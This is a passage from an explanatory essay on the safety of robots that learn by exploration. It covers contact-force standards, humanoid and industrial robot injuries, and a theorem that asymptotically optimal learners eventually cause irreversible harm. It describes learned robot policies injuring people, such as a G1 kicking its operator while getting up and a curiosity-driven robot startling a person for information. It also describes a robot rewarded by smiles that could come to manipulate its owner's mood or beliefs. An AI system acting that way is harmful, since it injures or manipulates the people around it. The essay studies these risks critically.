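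In the same model, the force peaks at a time (π/2)√(μ/k) after first contact, which in this example is about 28 milliseconds for a free chest and 4 milliseconds for a free hand. A policy that picks ten actions a second will usually still be carrying out the action that caused the collision when the force peaks. Early force-limiting designs estimated contact forces from changes in motor current and stopped the robot when they detected a touch, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). Stopping can prevent the long squeeze that follows a collision, but it usually comes too late to reduce the first peak, so the robot has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

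### How reliable the limits are

The force limits mark roughly where pain begins. Zanella and colleagues consider that a cautious choice, because pain normally starts before even mild injury. It is also practical, because most data on injury thresholds come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about minor harm to living people.

Experts disagree about how well supported the limits are. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues call most of them preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. According to a report from Fraunhofer IFF, the German research institute where Behrens works, the limits came from a literature survey and nobody had verified them in experiments on people. Zanella and colleagues trace them instead to University of Mainz tests, which measured pain thresholds in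 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body, and to earlier German recommendations, which supplied further force limits. The two accounts may partly describe different columns of the same table. The Mainz tests used slow pressure, and the allowance for sudden blows is a multiplier added afterwards. Fraunhofer IFF has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device, and proposes replacing the limits with its results. The Mainz volunteers were all adults, so the limits are a doubtful guide for a robot in a home with children.

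The estimate of the robot's mass is also rough. The mass a person feels in a collision, called the effective mass, depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule of using half the mass of the robot's moving parts was often too cautious. In some poses, though, the effective mass exceeds the estimate, so the permitted speed is too high. This seems a bigger problem for a robot that explores, because it will try poses that no engineer selected or checked.

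The model fits sharp objects least well. The underlying limit is a pressure, and the tabulated forces typically assume contact over about one square centimetre, so a smaller contact area lowers the permitted force. If the arm holds a screwdriver whose tip covers a twentieth of that area, the permitted force on a hand falls from 140 newtons to 7, and the permitted speed from 0.68 metres per second to about 0.03, which is too slow for most jobs. Roberta Nelson Shea of the cobot maker Universal Robots raised the issue when she introduced the 2016 specification, asking in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is an acceptable collaborative application.

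### Humanoids that hit people

The best-known recent injury involves a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Futurism describes footage in which a G1 loses its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appears to be its operator tries to catch it, but the robot falls, thrashes its limbs and hits him in the nose, making it bleed.

Eren Chen, who shared the footage and says he works for the rival firm Booster Robotics, blamed the way Unitree trains its robots. He said reinforcement learning had taught the G1 to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall", and that the kick was part of its attempt to get up. As a competitor's employee, Chen is not a neutral witness, but Futurism found other videos of G1s thrashing about after a fall, though not all fallen G1s do. If Chen is right, this was harm through indifference, because the training rewarded standing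 up and did not penalize hitting whoever was in the way. An onboard policy would have controlled the kick, even if a person had been directing the performance. There is no sign that the robot was still learning, and it was probably running a finished policy trained in simulation.

Futurism also mentions a video in which a G1 imitated a man's martial-arts moves and kicked him in the groin. The man was in effect operating the robot. In June 2026 another G1 reportedly kicked a child while under remote control. If it was remotely controlled, a person chose the movement, and a robot that couldn't learn could have caused the same injury.

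The most serious claims about a humanoid's strength come from a lawsuit against Figure, the company behind the home trials described earlier. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the suit in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

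Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, in which Gruendel says that he ran impact tests in July 2025 and that the robot hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. In the spring model, twenty times the force on the same body part stores 400 times the energy, though a simple spring is a poor model of bone that is about to break.

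The complaint also alleges that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Gruendel says he then pushed for an emergency stop button, and that the company cooperated at first but later largely abandoned the effort. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for "poor performance" and called his claims "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court. It is unclear from the passages Gizmodo quotes what commanded the punch or whether the robot was learning at the time.

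### Deaths and injuries in industry

Official figures cover a much older and larger group of machines. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) of the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) searched a national census of fatal work injuries by keyword and found 41 deaths. In 78% of the cases a robot struck the worker, and 83% involved stationary robots. Many of the deaths happened during maintenance, according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*.

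The total is uncertain. NIOSH researchers had earlier counted more deaths over a shorter period, 61 between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. The two counts probably use different definitions of a robot-related death, and neither gives a rate per robot or per hour of work.

Non-fatal injuries follow a similar pattern. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in severe injury reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

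Most of these machines almost certainly followed a programmed sequence, because industrial robots worked that way throughout the period and most still do. The danger arose when a person was somewhere the program had not allowed for. In Korea, Lee and colleagues found that 43% of accidents happened during maintenance and 46% during operation. Accidents during operation typically involved an interruption, such as a worker reaching in to remove debris without stopping the robot properly.

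This pattern matters for learning robots because they may need people to step in more often than programmed ones do. FIND, for example, needed someone to rearrange the scene about every twelve minutes. If each rearrangement requires reaching into the arm's workspace, people could do so more often in a day of learning than in a month of routine production. A worker who has watched a programmed arm repeat one movement all morning can also roughly predict where it will go next, but that is much harder with an arm that is still trying things out.

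### No recorded injury from exploration

No injury in these accounts is attributed to a robot that was exploring. This is only mildly reassuring, because Lee and colleagues classify accidents by type, task and body part, which would not reveal whether a robot was learning. An investigator who found an arm in an unexpected position might well write "malfunction", whatever had caused the movement.

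Few people have spent time near robots that are exploring, so few accidents would probably be on record even if exploration were quite dangerous per hour. If Chen's explanation is correct, the G1's kick is the closest case, because the robot injured someone with a movement it had learned earlier by trial and error, in training that did not account for that person.

### Barriers, stops and energy limits

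The oldest protection is a fence with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. It works well only if people enter through the gate. In 1984 a robot in Michigan pinned a die-casting operator against a safety pole and killed him, according to Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019). He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. He apparently climbed over, through or around the safety rail, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor. The rail's gate had an interlock, but nothing inside the rail could detect him.

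An interlock can also fail to protect someone who enters through the gate. On 5 February 2019 an employee entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door. A robotic arm then hit the employee and ruptured their intestines, as The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reports from OSHA's records. A door interlock detects whether the door is closed, but not whether someone is inside, so the cell also needs sensors that detect a person or a lock that only the person inside can release.

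Where a fence is impractical, engineers can use scanners or cameras to slow the robot as someone approaches and stop it before contact. ISO/TS 15066 calls this speed and separation monitoring. In the specification's three other modes, the robot stops and holds still while a person is in the shared space, a person guides it by hand, or it keeps working under the contact limits calculated above. The last mode, power and force limiting, makes the robot slow even when nobody is near, so some researchers switch between it and separation monitoring according to the person's distance.

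The final draft of the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for installing industrial robots, also included a simpler option. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes it as a reduced-speed mode in which any contact counts as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 metres per second. The worked example casts some doubt on that threshold, because for a 10 kg effective mass the stricter formula gives limits of 0.16 metres per second for a trapped hand and 0.08 for a trapped face.

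Stopping a humanoid safely in an emergency is harder than stopping a robot arm. An arm bolted to a bench can usually brake and hold its position. A humanoid needs power and active control to stay upright, so cutting the power to keep it from hitting someone may make it fall on them. It would probably be safer to have the robot crouch or sit down first, but that takes time and depends on a control system that may have failed.

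Limiting a learning robot's energy has an advantage over listing forbidden movements, because the limit also covers movements that nobody predicted. One method is the virtual energy tank, in which software starts with a fixed energy allowance and deducts the energy the motors add to the robot's motion. When the allowance runs out, the controller can add no more. Zanella and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning agent that learned to work within such an allowance, and they argue that the limit can hold both during and after learning.

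They also describe two ways an energy allowance can fail. If engineers set it too high, perhaps because they can't tell how much energy the task requires, the robot can do serious harm without using it up. Even a permitted amount of energy can produce a sudden, dangerous movement if the motors deliver it all at once, so newer designs limit power as well. Neither limit helps prevent injuries from a knife or a cup of hot coffee.

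### What the rules require

ISO first published ISO 10218-2 in 2011 and revised it in 2025. Zanella and colleagues report that the new edition includes the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged in an annex. The standard therefore still uses limits that researchers called preliminary. The revision also now treats only an application, rather than a robot by itself, as collaborative. An application is a particular robot with its tools, task and surroundings, and someone has to design, verify and validate it as a whole.

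Assessing safety for each application is sensible for an ordinary cobot, since the same arm may be harmless with a sponge and dangerous with a blade. It suits a learning robot less well, because a safety engineer can validate only the movements and objects the application involves on the day of the assessment. If the robot later learns to reach across the bench or use a different tool, the application has changed and the assessment arguably no longer covers it. Physical limits on force, speed and reach would still apply, provided the learning process can't alter them.

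Humanoids do not yet have their own finished standard. ISO is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. Novanta, a company in the drafting group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That would mean publication around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that started in January 2026.

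The draft would not cover most of the humanoid incidents described above. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover performances in front of a crowd or robots in homes. For homes, ISO refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and concluded that safety standards are lagging behind the technology. Companies are already testing humanoids in homes.

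ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union's Machinery Regulation is law, and it covers machines that keep learning, which it describes as having "self-evolving behaviour". As adopted in 2023, it requires makers to design the control system so that such a machine never acts outside its defined task and movement space. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. An independent body must assess any self-learning component that performs a safety function, such as detecting people. The Regulation is due to apply from January 2027.

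A maker could not meet those requirements with an unconstrained learning robot, which has no defined task or movement space. But limiting where the robot may move does not restrict what it may try there. A home robot's movement space might be the whole kitchen, including where someone is standing.

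## Why trying everything leads to irreversible harm

A robot that runs a small risk often enough is running a large one. Suppose each episode carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone. The figure is an assumption, because nobody appears to have measured the real one. Call it p. If p stays the same and the episodes are independent, the robot gets through one episode without an injury with probability 1 − p, and through n episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one serious injury is therefore

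1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

FIND, Fang and colleagues' robot arm, completed 456 practice episodes on its own in six hours. At the assumed risk, the chance of a serious injury is about 4.5% over 456 episodes and about 63% over 10,000. At FIND's pace, one robot running nonstop would reach 10,000 episodes in five and a half days, and a hundred robots together would reach that total in less than an hour and a half.

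| Episodes | Chance of an injury if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of an injury if p is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 456 | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 63% |

If each episode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury, 10,000 episodes will cause one injury on average. The chance of at least one injury is about 63%, because some runs of that length would include more than one injury and others none.

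It is also hard to measure p. By a statistical rule of thumb, after n trials without a bad event, its true chance could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). So after 456 episodes without an injury, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 150. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 episodes without an injury, or more than two weeks of non-stop practice at FIND's pace. The robot's policy would also keep changing while the engineers measured the risk.

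### When the risk falls as the robot learns

The formula assumes that p never changes, which is unfair to a robot that learns. If the chance of injury is p₁ in the first episode, p₂ in the second and so on, the chance of at least one injury becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Over an unlimited number of episodes, a robot is certain to injure someone eventually if the sum of the risks from each episode grows without limit. If the sum stays finite, and no single episode is certain to injure someone, the total chance of an injury stays below 100%.

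Suppose the risk that a robot injures someone is 1 in 10,000 per episode for the first thousand episodes and halves with every further thousand. The risks then add up to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, and the chance that the robot ever injures anyone is about 18%.

Now suppose the risk is 1 in 100 in the first episode, 1 in 200 in the second, 1 in 300 in the third and so on. These risks also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so an injury is certain in the end. It may take a very long time. The chance of an injury is about 13% after a million episodes and doesn't reach 50% until about 10³⁰ episodes. A robot can therefore be certain to injure someone eventually, yet almost nobody would need to worry about it, which matters for the theorem below.

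### Environments where every mistake can be repaired

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem of irreversible harm by assuming that the environment is ergodic. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally describes an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Formally, for any two states s and s′, some policy must take the learner from s to s′ with probability 1.

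Exploration is simple under ergodicity, the assumption that the learner can always get back to earlier states. The learner can head for whichever states it has visited least, since the worst outcome is some wasted time. Moldovan and Abbeel criticize researchers for presenting ergodicity as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter that has crashed can't fly back to where it was. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that the guarantees no longer hold when the assumption fails, and they propose algorithms that keep the learner able to return.

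A typical guarantee limits regret, the reward that a learner loses because it has to learn. If the best policy earns ρ* per step on average, regret after T steps is

R_T = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

Tuynman and Ortner (2022), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents*, state the usual assumption plainly: the learner can always recover from taking one wrong action. They measure how hard recovery can be by the diameter, D. For each pair of states, take the average number of steps that the quickest policy needs to get from one to the other. D is the largest of these averages. For a standard algorithm in an environment with S states and A actions, regret grows no faster than about

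D · S · √(A·T),

leaving out logarithmic factors.

For the widget arm, the slowest recovery might be picking up a dropped part and putting it back on the tray, say 40 steps. Then D = 40 and the formula gives a finite limit on regret. But if the states include "the worker has lost a finger", no policy leads from there back to "the worker has all her fingers". The average number of steps back is infinite, so D is too. The limit on regret is then also infinite, so any learner meets it, even one that never improves.

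Researchers know about this restriction. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) explains that a useful bound requires some limit on how the states connect. *REGAL* (2012) relaxes the restriction to allow states that the learner will eventually leave for good, whatever it does. A state in which the worker is uninjured doesn't qualify, because a careful robot could keep the worker uninjured. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still gives its bounds for environments with a finite diameter.

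An engineer can make the model of the factory ergodic by leaving the worker out of its list of states. The tray resets, D is 40 again and the mathematics is correct, but the guarantee then covers only the widgets, not the worker.

Even a valid regret bound wouldn't prevent repeated harm. Suppose each injury reduces the reward by one point and the bound limits regret to √T after T steps. The robot could then cause up to 1,000 injuries in its first million steps and up to 10,000 in its first hundred million. It would still be learning well by the usual standard, because the maximum injury rate would have fallen from 1 in 1,000 steps to 1 in 10,000.

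### Averages that hide a disaster

Irreversible outcomes also make average reward a less reliable way to judge a policy. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, so a learner that maximises its average reward for a single trip goes through the crowd.

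A robot that always takes the direct route makes an average of 99 successful deliveries before someone destroys it, earning 99 × 90 = 8,910 points. If it always took the safe route, it would pass that total on its 112th trip and keep earning points.

Baumann and colleagues apply the word "ergodic" to the reward itself. They call a reward process ergodic if the average over many robots at one moment equals the average over one robot's whole life. The two averages may differ if the learner can get stuck in a state for good, or if rewards compound. In their coin game, a player's money grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. The average over all players rises by 5% a round, yet almost every player ends up close to zero. When researchers trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to choose how much to bet on each toss, the policies it learned still lost money over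 time.

For bystanders, though, this second kind of ergodicity can be misleading. Suppose the robot in the example instead breaks someone's leg on 1% of direct trips, then completes the delivery as usual. If the reward doesn't count the injury, the direct route earns 90 points every time, so the average reward is the same across many robots as it is for one robot over time. The reward process is perfectly ergodic even though the harm is permanent. A robot that risks its own destruction could lose future reward, but this one loses no reward when it injures someone.

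### Guaranteed to do well in the end

Sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, is a demanding standard because a learner has to do nearly as well as it could have done from the very beginning. Algorithms designed to meet it in ergodic environments are well known to fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a much more forgiving standard isn't safer.

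In this setting, the learner takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment never resets, and what happens next may depend on the whole history so far, so the rules can change after a billion steps. The only restriction is that the environment must be computable, meaning a computer program could calculate its probabilities to any desired precision.

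The value of a policy is the weighted average of its expected rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Value also lies between 0 and 1. V* is the best value any policy could achieve from the learner's present position, and V is the value of the policy the learner is following.

- A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, V* − V shrinks to zero with probability 1.
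- A learner is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the average of V* − V over all steps so far shrinks to zero with probability 1.

Suppose a learner must choose between two levers, one that gives a reward two times in three and one that gives it one time in three. If it pulls the worse lever only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it meets the weak standard, because its mistakes become a negligible fraction of its steps. It fails the strong standard because at each of those steps its performance again falls short of the best possible by the same amount.

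Both standards compare the learner with the best it could do from where it is now, so past mistakes don't count against it. They require only that the learner not go on missing opportunities forever. A robot that wrecks its own gripper in the first week still satisfies the definition if it afterwards does the best that a robot with a wrecked gripper can do, because V* has fallen along with V. A robot that cripples a worker and works flawlessly from then on also satisfies it.

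### One more try

Cohen and colleagues prove that this requirement is enough to cause irreversible harm, given one assumption about the real environment. The assumption, which they call No Heaven, is that the learner's value never approaches 1, so the learner can't keep getting near-maximal reward for ever. The widget arm easily meets this assumption because it earns nothing during the many steps between finished widgets.

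The Try Everything lemma follows from this. A strongly asymptotically optimal learner will try every computable way of behaving in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up. It will try each one infinitely often, for any finite number of steps in a row.

The arm can illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose the recurring situation is a colleague's hand resting on the bench, and the behaviour is reaching straight through that spot. Suppose too that the arm has done this seven times, with bad results, and never does it again.

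A second world could be identical to the real one until the arm reaches through the hand for the eighth time, after which every reward is the maximum forever. This world is absurd, but it is computable, because a programmer could create it by adding a counter and one rule to a program for the real world. The guarantee therefore has to hold there too.

If the arm never makes the eighth reach, it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the second world, V* equals 1 every time the hand is on the bench, because one more reach would bring maximal reward for ever. But by the No Heaven assumption, the arm's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, so the arm isn't asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the guarantee. The arm must therefore make the eighth reach, and the same argument applies to every later one.

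No amount of experience in the real world, even seven million bad results, can rule out a world that differs from it only after the next attempt.

### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

The theorem follows quickly. Cohen and colleagues call an event "accessible infinitely often" if there is some course of action and some recognisable situation such that

- the situation comes up infinitely often, and
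- following the course of action from there for k steps causes the event with at least some fixed probability ε, greater than zero.

By the lemma, the learner will follow that course of action infinitely often. Each time, the chance that the event doesn't happen is at most 1 − ε, so the chance that it still hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. This is the formula from the beginning of this section, with ε in place of p and no limit on n.

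For a strongly asymptotically optimal learner in a world without a heaven, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. The result for a weakly optimal learner is slightly weaker. Either the event happens, or the opportunities for it stop making up a steady fraction of the learner's time.

Cohen and colleagues were mainly thinking of the event "the learner is destroyed". They call the learner incapacitated if it can no longer cause that event, reasoning that an advanced system in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its normal capacity before it became unable to destroy itself. Their paper's title comes from this idea.

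The theorem covers any event, including "the robot injures a person". The paper defines an event as a set of complete histories of actions, observations and rewards, so the injury must be recognisable, at least in principle, from the robot's own record. An injury that left no trace in the cameras or joint sensors would fall outside the theorem. The paper suggests counting the learner as destroyed if a human who read the record would agree, with more than 90% probability, that it seemed to have been destroyed. Injury could be defined in the same way.

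Under that definition, a strongly optimal robot in a world without a heaven will injure someone unless injuring people becomes inaccessible. This could happen if a fence keeps people out of reach for good, the robot wrecks itself first, or everyone learns to stay away from it. An injury also counts as inaccessible if its chance keeps shrinking towards zero with each opportunity, even though it could still happen.

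A factory arm can do its job almost as well without access to people. A home-care robot that can no longer put anyone at risk probably can't lift them out of bed either, so it is fair to call it "incapacitated". The theorem still applies to a fenced robot, because getting past the fence is also an event. A fence protects people from a robot that learns this way only if getting past it is impossible, or becomes impossible before the robot does it.

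The theorem applies to good outcomes as well as harmful ones. If the same robot keeps getting the chance, it will also, at some point, hand its colleague a part perfectly. But it can repeat or improve on that success the next day, while a serious injury is permanent.

### A learner that stops exploring

The theorem does not apply to a learner that gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to each possible world, updates these probabilities as evidence arrives, and takes the action with the highest expected value.

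The learner has two actions. The safe one always earns ½. The other might earn 1, but only from some unknown step i onwards, and before that it earns 0. The learner begins with a probability of ½ that the second action never pays at all. It spreads the other ½ over the possible starting steps, giving step i a probability of

1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2)).

That comes to ¼ for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and so on. Each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's.

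If the learner always plays safe, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries the second action once, at step 0, and goes back to the safe one if it earns nothing. With probability ¼ the action pays from the start and the value is 1. Otherwise the learner loses one step's reward and gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Altogether,

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875.

This is more than 0.5, so the learner should explore.

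Now suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and earns nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100. The remaining ones had a combined probability of only 1/204 to begin with, against ½ for "never". After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, "never" has a probability of 102/103. Even if we generously assume that a further try would succeed in every other remaining world, its value is at most

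(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5. Waiting doesn't help, because the safe action gives no information about the other one, so the learner never tries the other one again.

This learner may be making a mistake. If the second action starts to give a higher reward at step 500, the learner will never find out, and will get half the reward it could from then on. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, and neither is AIXI, an idealised Bayesian learner that considers every computable world and may also stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, given what trying everything leads to. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

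The example shows that it can be rational to stop exploring, but it doesn't show that a Bayesian robot would be safe, because nothing in the example is dangerous. The learner stops because each try takes half a point off its score, and it is most inclined to try at the start, when it has the least information.

Suppose the first try also carried the 1 in 10,000 risk of a serious injury. Exploring is worth 0.5875 − 0.5 = 0.0875 more than playing safe, so the learner would hold back only if the injury counted as a loss of more than 875, while the best possible lifetime in this setting is worth 1. A designer could get the right behaviour by making all the ordinary rewards tiny compared with the penalty, but would have to think of doing so.

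### Does the theorem apply to real robots?

Taken literally, the argument doesn't apply to any deployed robot, as far as the published designs show. Cohen and colleagues identify three notable learners known to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and all three are theoretical. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq, the one that meets the strong standard. The more information Inq expects to gain, the more likely it is to explore, and it considers exploratory expeditions of every length. It starts with a probability for each computable environment, based on the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. No algorithm can find that length in general, so researchers can only run approximations of Inq.

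Ordinary exploration methods don't meet the definition of trying everything. A robot that explores at random with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about something that appears less and less often. FIND can't try everything either, because its task list is fixed and its corrections are bounded.

The demand for success in all computable environments is also excessive. The proof depends on including a world where hitting someone's hand for the eighth time brings endless reward. An engineer can leave such worlds out, and a learner designed for a narrower range may stop trying actions that have always gone badly. Cohen and colleagues state that their result concerns learners that can't exclude any computable environment in advance.

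The theorem doesn't specify when the harm will happen. "With probability 1" applies over infinitely many episodes, and real robots wear out. The robot whose risk fell as 1 in 100, 1 in 200, 1 in 300 was also certain to injure someone eventually, but it would probably have needed far more episodes than any fleet will ever complete.

Their own experiment shows that the problem can appear in a finite time. They tested approximations of the three learners in a simulated ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps. Each square had a 20% chance of being a trap, and falling into one meant a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The learners started out treating "trap" as one of four equally likely contents for each square, but they still explored until they fell in. They did worse than a mentor that moved at random but knew where the traps were. This was a small test, averaged over 20 runs,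 in a world with far more traps than a typical kitchen.

For cruder robots, the same conclusion follows without asymptotic optimality or an imaginary world with endless reward, because their random choices never stop. The epsilon-greedy widget arm chooses among ten actions ten times a second, and 10% of its choices are random. Each action therefore has at least a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen each time, and any particular sequence of three actions has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. On average, that sequence occurs at least once every 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If it would injure someone standing at the bench, and someone is always standing there, the robot will probably injure someone within a week.

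Longer sequences of actions take much longer to come up by chance, perhaps about 32 years for a sequence of five. Engineers can also reduce the share of random actions fast enough to keep the total risk small. A randomly exploring arm is therefore mostly dangerous because of short, simple movements, such as a swing across the next workplace.

### What survives the objections

The theorem shows that no learner can be guaranteed both to find the best behaviour in every possible world and never to do something irreversible, unless the irreversible thing is out of reach. Designers have to give up one of these guarantees. For robots near people, it seems easy to choose to give up the first, because little is lost if a home robot never discovers the fastest way to carry soup.

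Cohen and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the problem is fundamental, because the result holds in such general environments. They argue that it won't fade as AI improves, whereas crashes by self-driving cars might. That is true of a learner that has to find out everything for itself. It is less convincing for machines that start with a great deal of knowledge, since knowledge lets a learner rule out dangerous experiments without doing them. But that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the robot's own trials, and it has to be right about the dangers that matter.

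In the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one of the paper's authors called the result "nothing too surprising" and concluded that exploration isn't safe, so a person or some other trusted entity should do it instead. The paper proposes a learner called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor.

Later research has generally tried to work around the theorem and has not overturned it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes theoretical work on irreversible harm as still limited. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) shows that a learner's average regret can approach zero even where some mistakes are permanent, provided it can ask a mentor and what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Baumann and colleagues review three methods that train a learner to do well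 over one long life instead of on average over many, but researchers have tried these only on simple tasks so far.

Another way to avoid irreversible harm is to change the environment. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising a child. For years, parents try to keep the child's surroundings nearly ergodic in the respects that matter, so that she may break an arm but not her neck. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post added that toddlers do grow into capable adults, which is some evidence that a protected explorer can still learn enough.

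The comparison works less well for a robot, because a nursery mostly protects the child who is exploring. Soft floors and cheap spare parts can make nearly every mistake repairable for the robot, but they don't protect a person in the room, whose injuries may be permanent. To make the practice room nearly ergodic, the robot's owners would have to keep people out or limit the robot so strictly that it couldn't do anyone lasting harm.

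## When people are part of the experiment

Keeping people out of the room where a robot practices works only if the robot can learn its job without them. A robot can learn to stack cubes in an empty room, but not to steady someone on the stairs or merge into traffic. People can enter a robot's trials in three ways.

A person can be an obstacle in a trial, as when a colleague's hand is in the path of a robot arm that is learning about widgets. The arm learns nothing useful from the hand, so a fence protects the colleague without hindering the learning.

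A robot's reward can come from a person. A home robot, for example, might earn a point whenever its owner smiles or presses a thumbs-up button. Fencing the robot off from its owner would remove the danger to her, but it would also cut off the reward. The learning algorithm also reinforces any behaviour that produces a smile, which could include changing the owner's mood, her beliefs or what she gets to see.

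A robot can also study a person, earning reward or making better predictions by finding out how she responds to things.

### A block or a person

Suppose a robot with a curiosity reward is at a table with a wooden block and a person. It can push the block or lunge towards the person. Its reward is expected information gain, measured in bits as in the drawer example.

The robot has pushed this block hundreds of times. It is 99% sure that the block will slide as usual and leaves 1% for the possibility that someone has glued it down. One push would settle the matter, so the expected gain is

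−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The robot met the person this morning. It thinks she is equally likely to be jumpy, in which case she flinches when startled, or calm, in which case she doesn't. If one lunge would settle that, the expected gain is

−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit,

which is the most that any yes-or-no question can yield. Startling her earns about twelve times as much as pushing the block, so the robot startles her.

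The formula has no term for her fright, for the tea she spills on her arm or for whether she agreed to any of this. A designer could subtract a penalty and have the robot maximise

information gain − λ × expected harm,

where λ sets how much a unit of harm costs. The robot would leave her alone if the penalty for a lunge came to more than 0.92 bits. But the robot then needs a good estimate of the harm from an action it has never tried on her. Consent fits this formula even less well, because enough information could outweigh any fixed price for ignoring a refusal. It makes more sense to treat consent as a rule about which actions the robot may consider at all.

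### Unpredictable people and learnable people

In this example, the robot gains one bit by startling the person only because her reaction reveals something lasting about her. If she flinched at random half the time, whatever her character, and the robot already knew that, startling her would teach it no more than tossing a coin it knows to be fair.

A reward for prediction error ignores this distinction, so a robot trained with it could watch TV static forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. One remedy is to reward learning progress, the fall in prediction error over time. If the robot's error on the static was 0.25 yesterday and is still 0.25 today, it gets no reward. If its error on a new toy fell from 0.25 to 0.10, its reward is 0.15. Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) reviewed such methods in *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction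 in the real-world* and judged that researchers had applied them only to simple problems.

Another remedy is to train several prediction models on the same experience and reward the robot where their predictions disagree. With enough data, all the models learn that a fair coin lands heads half the time, so they agree and the reward disappears, even though the next toss is still unpredictable.

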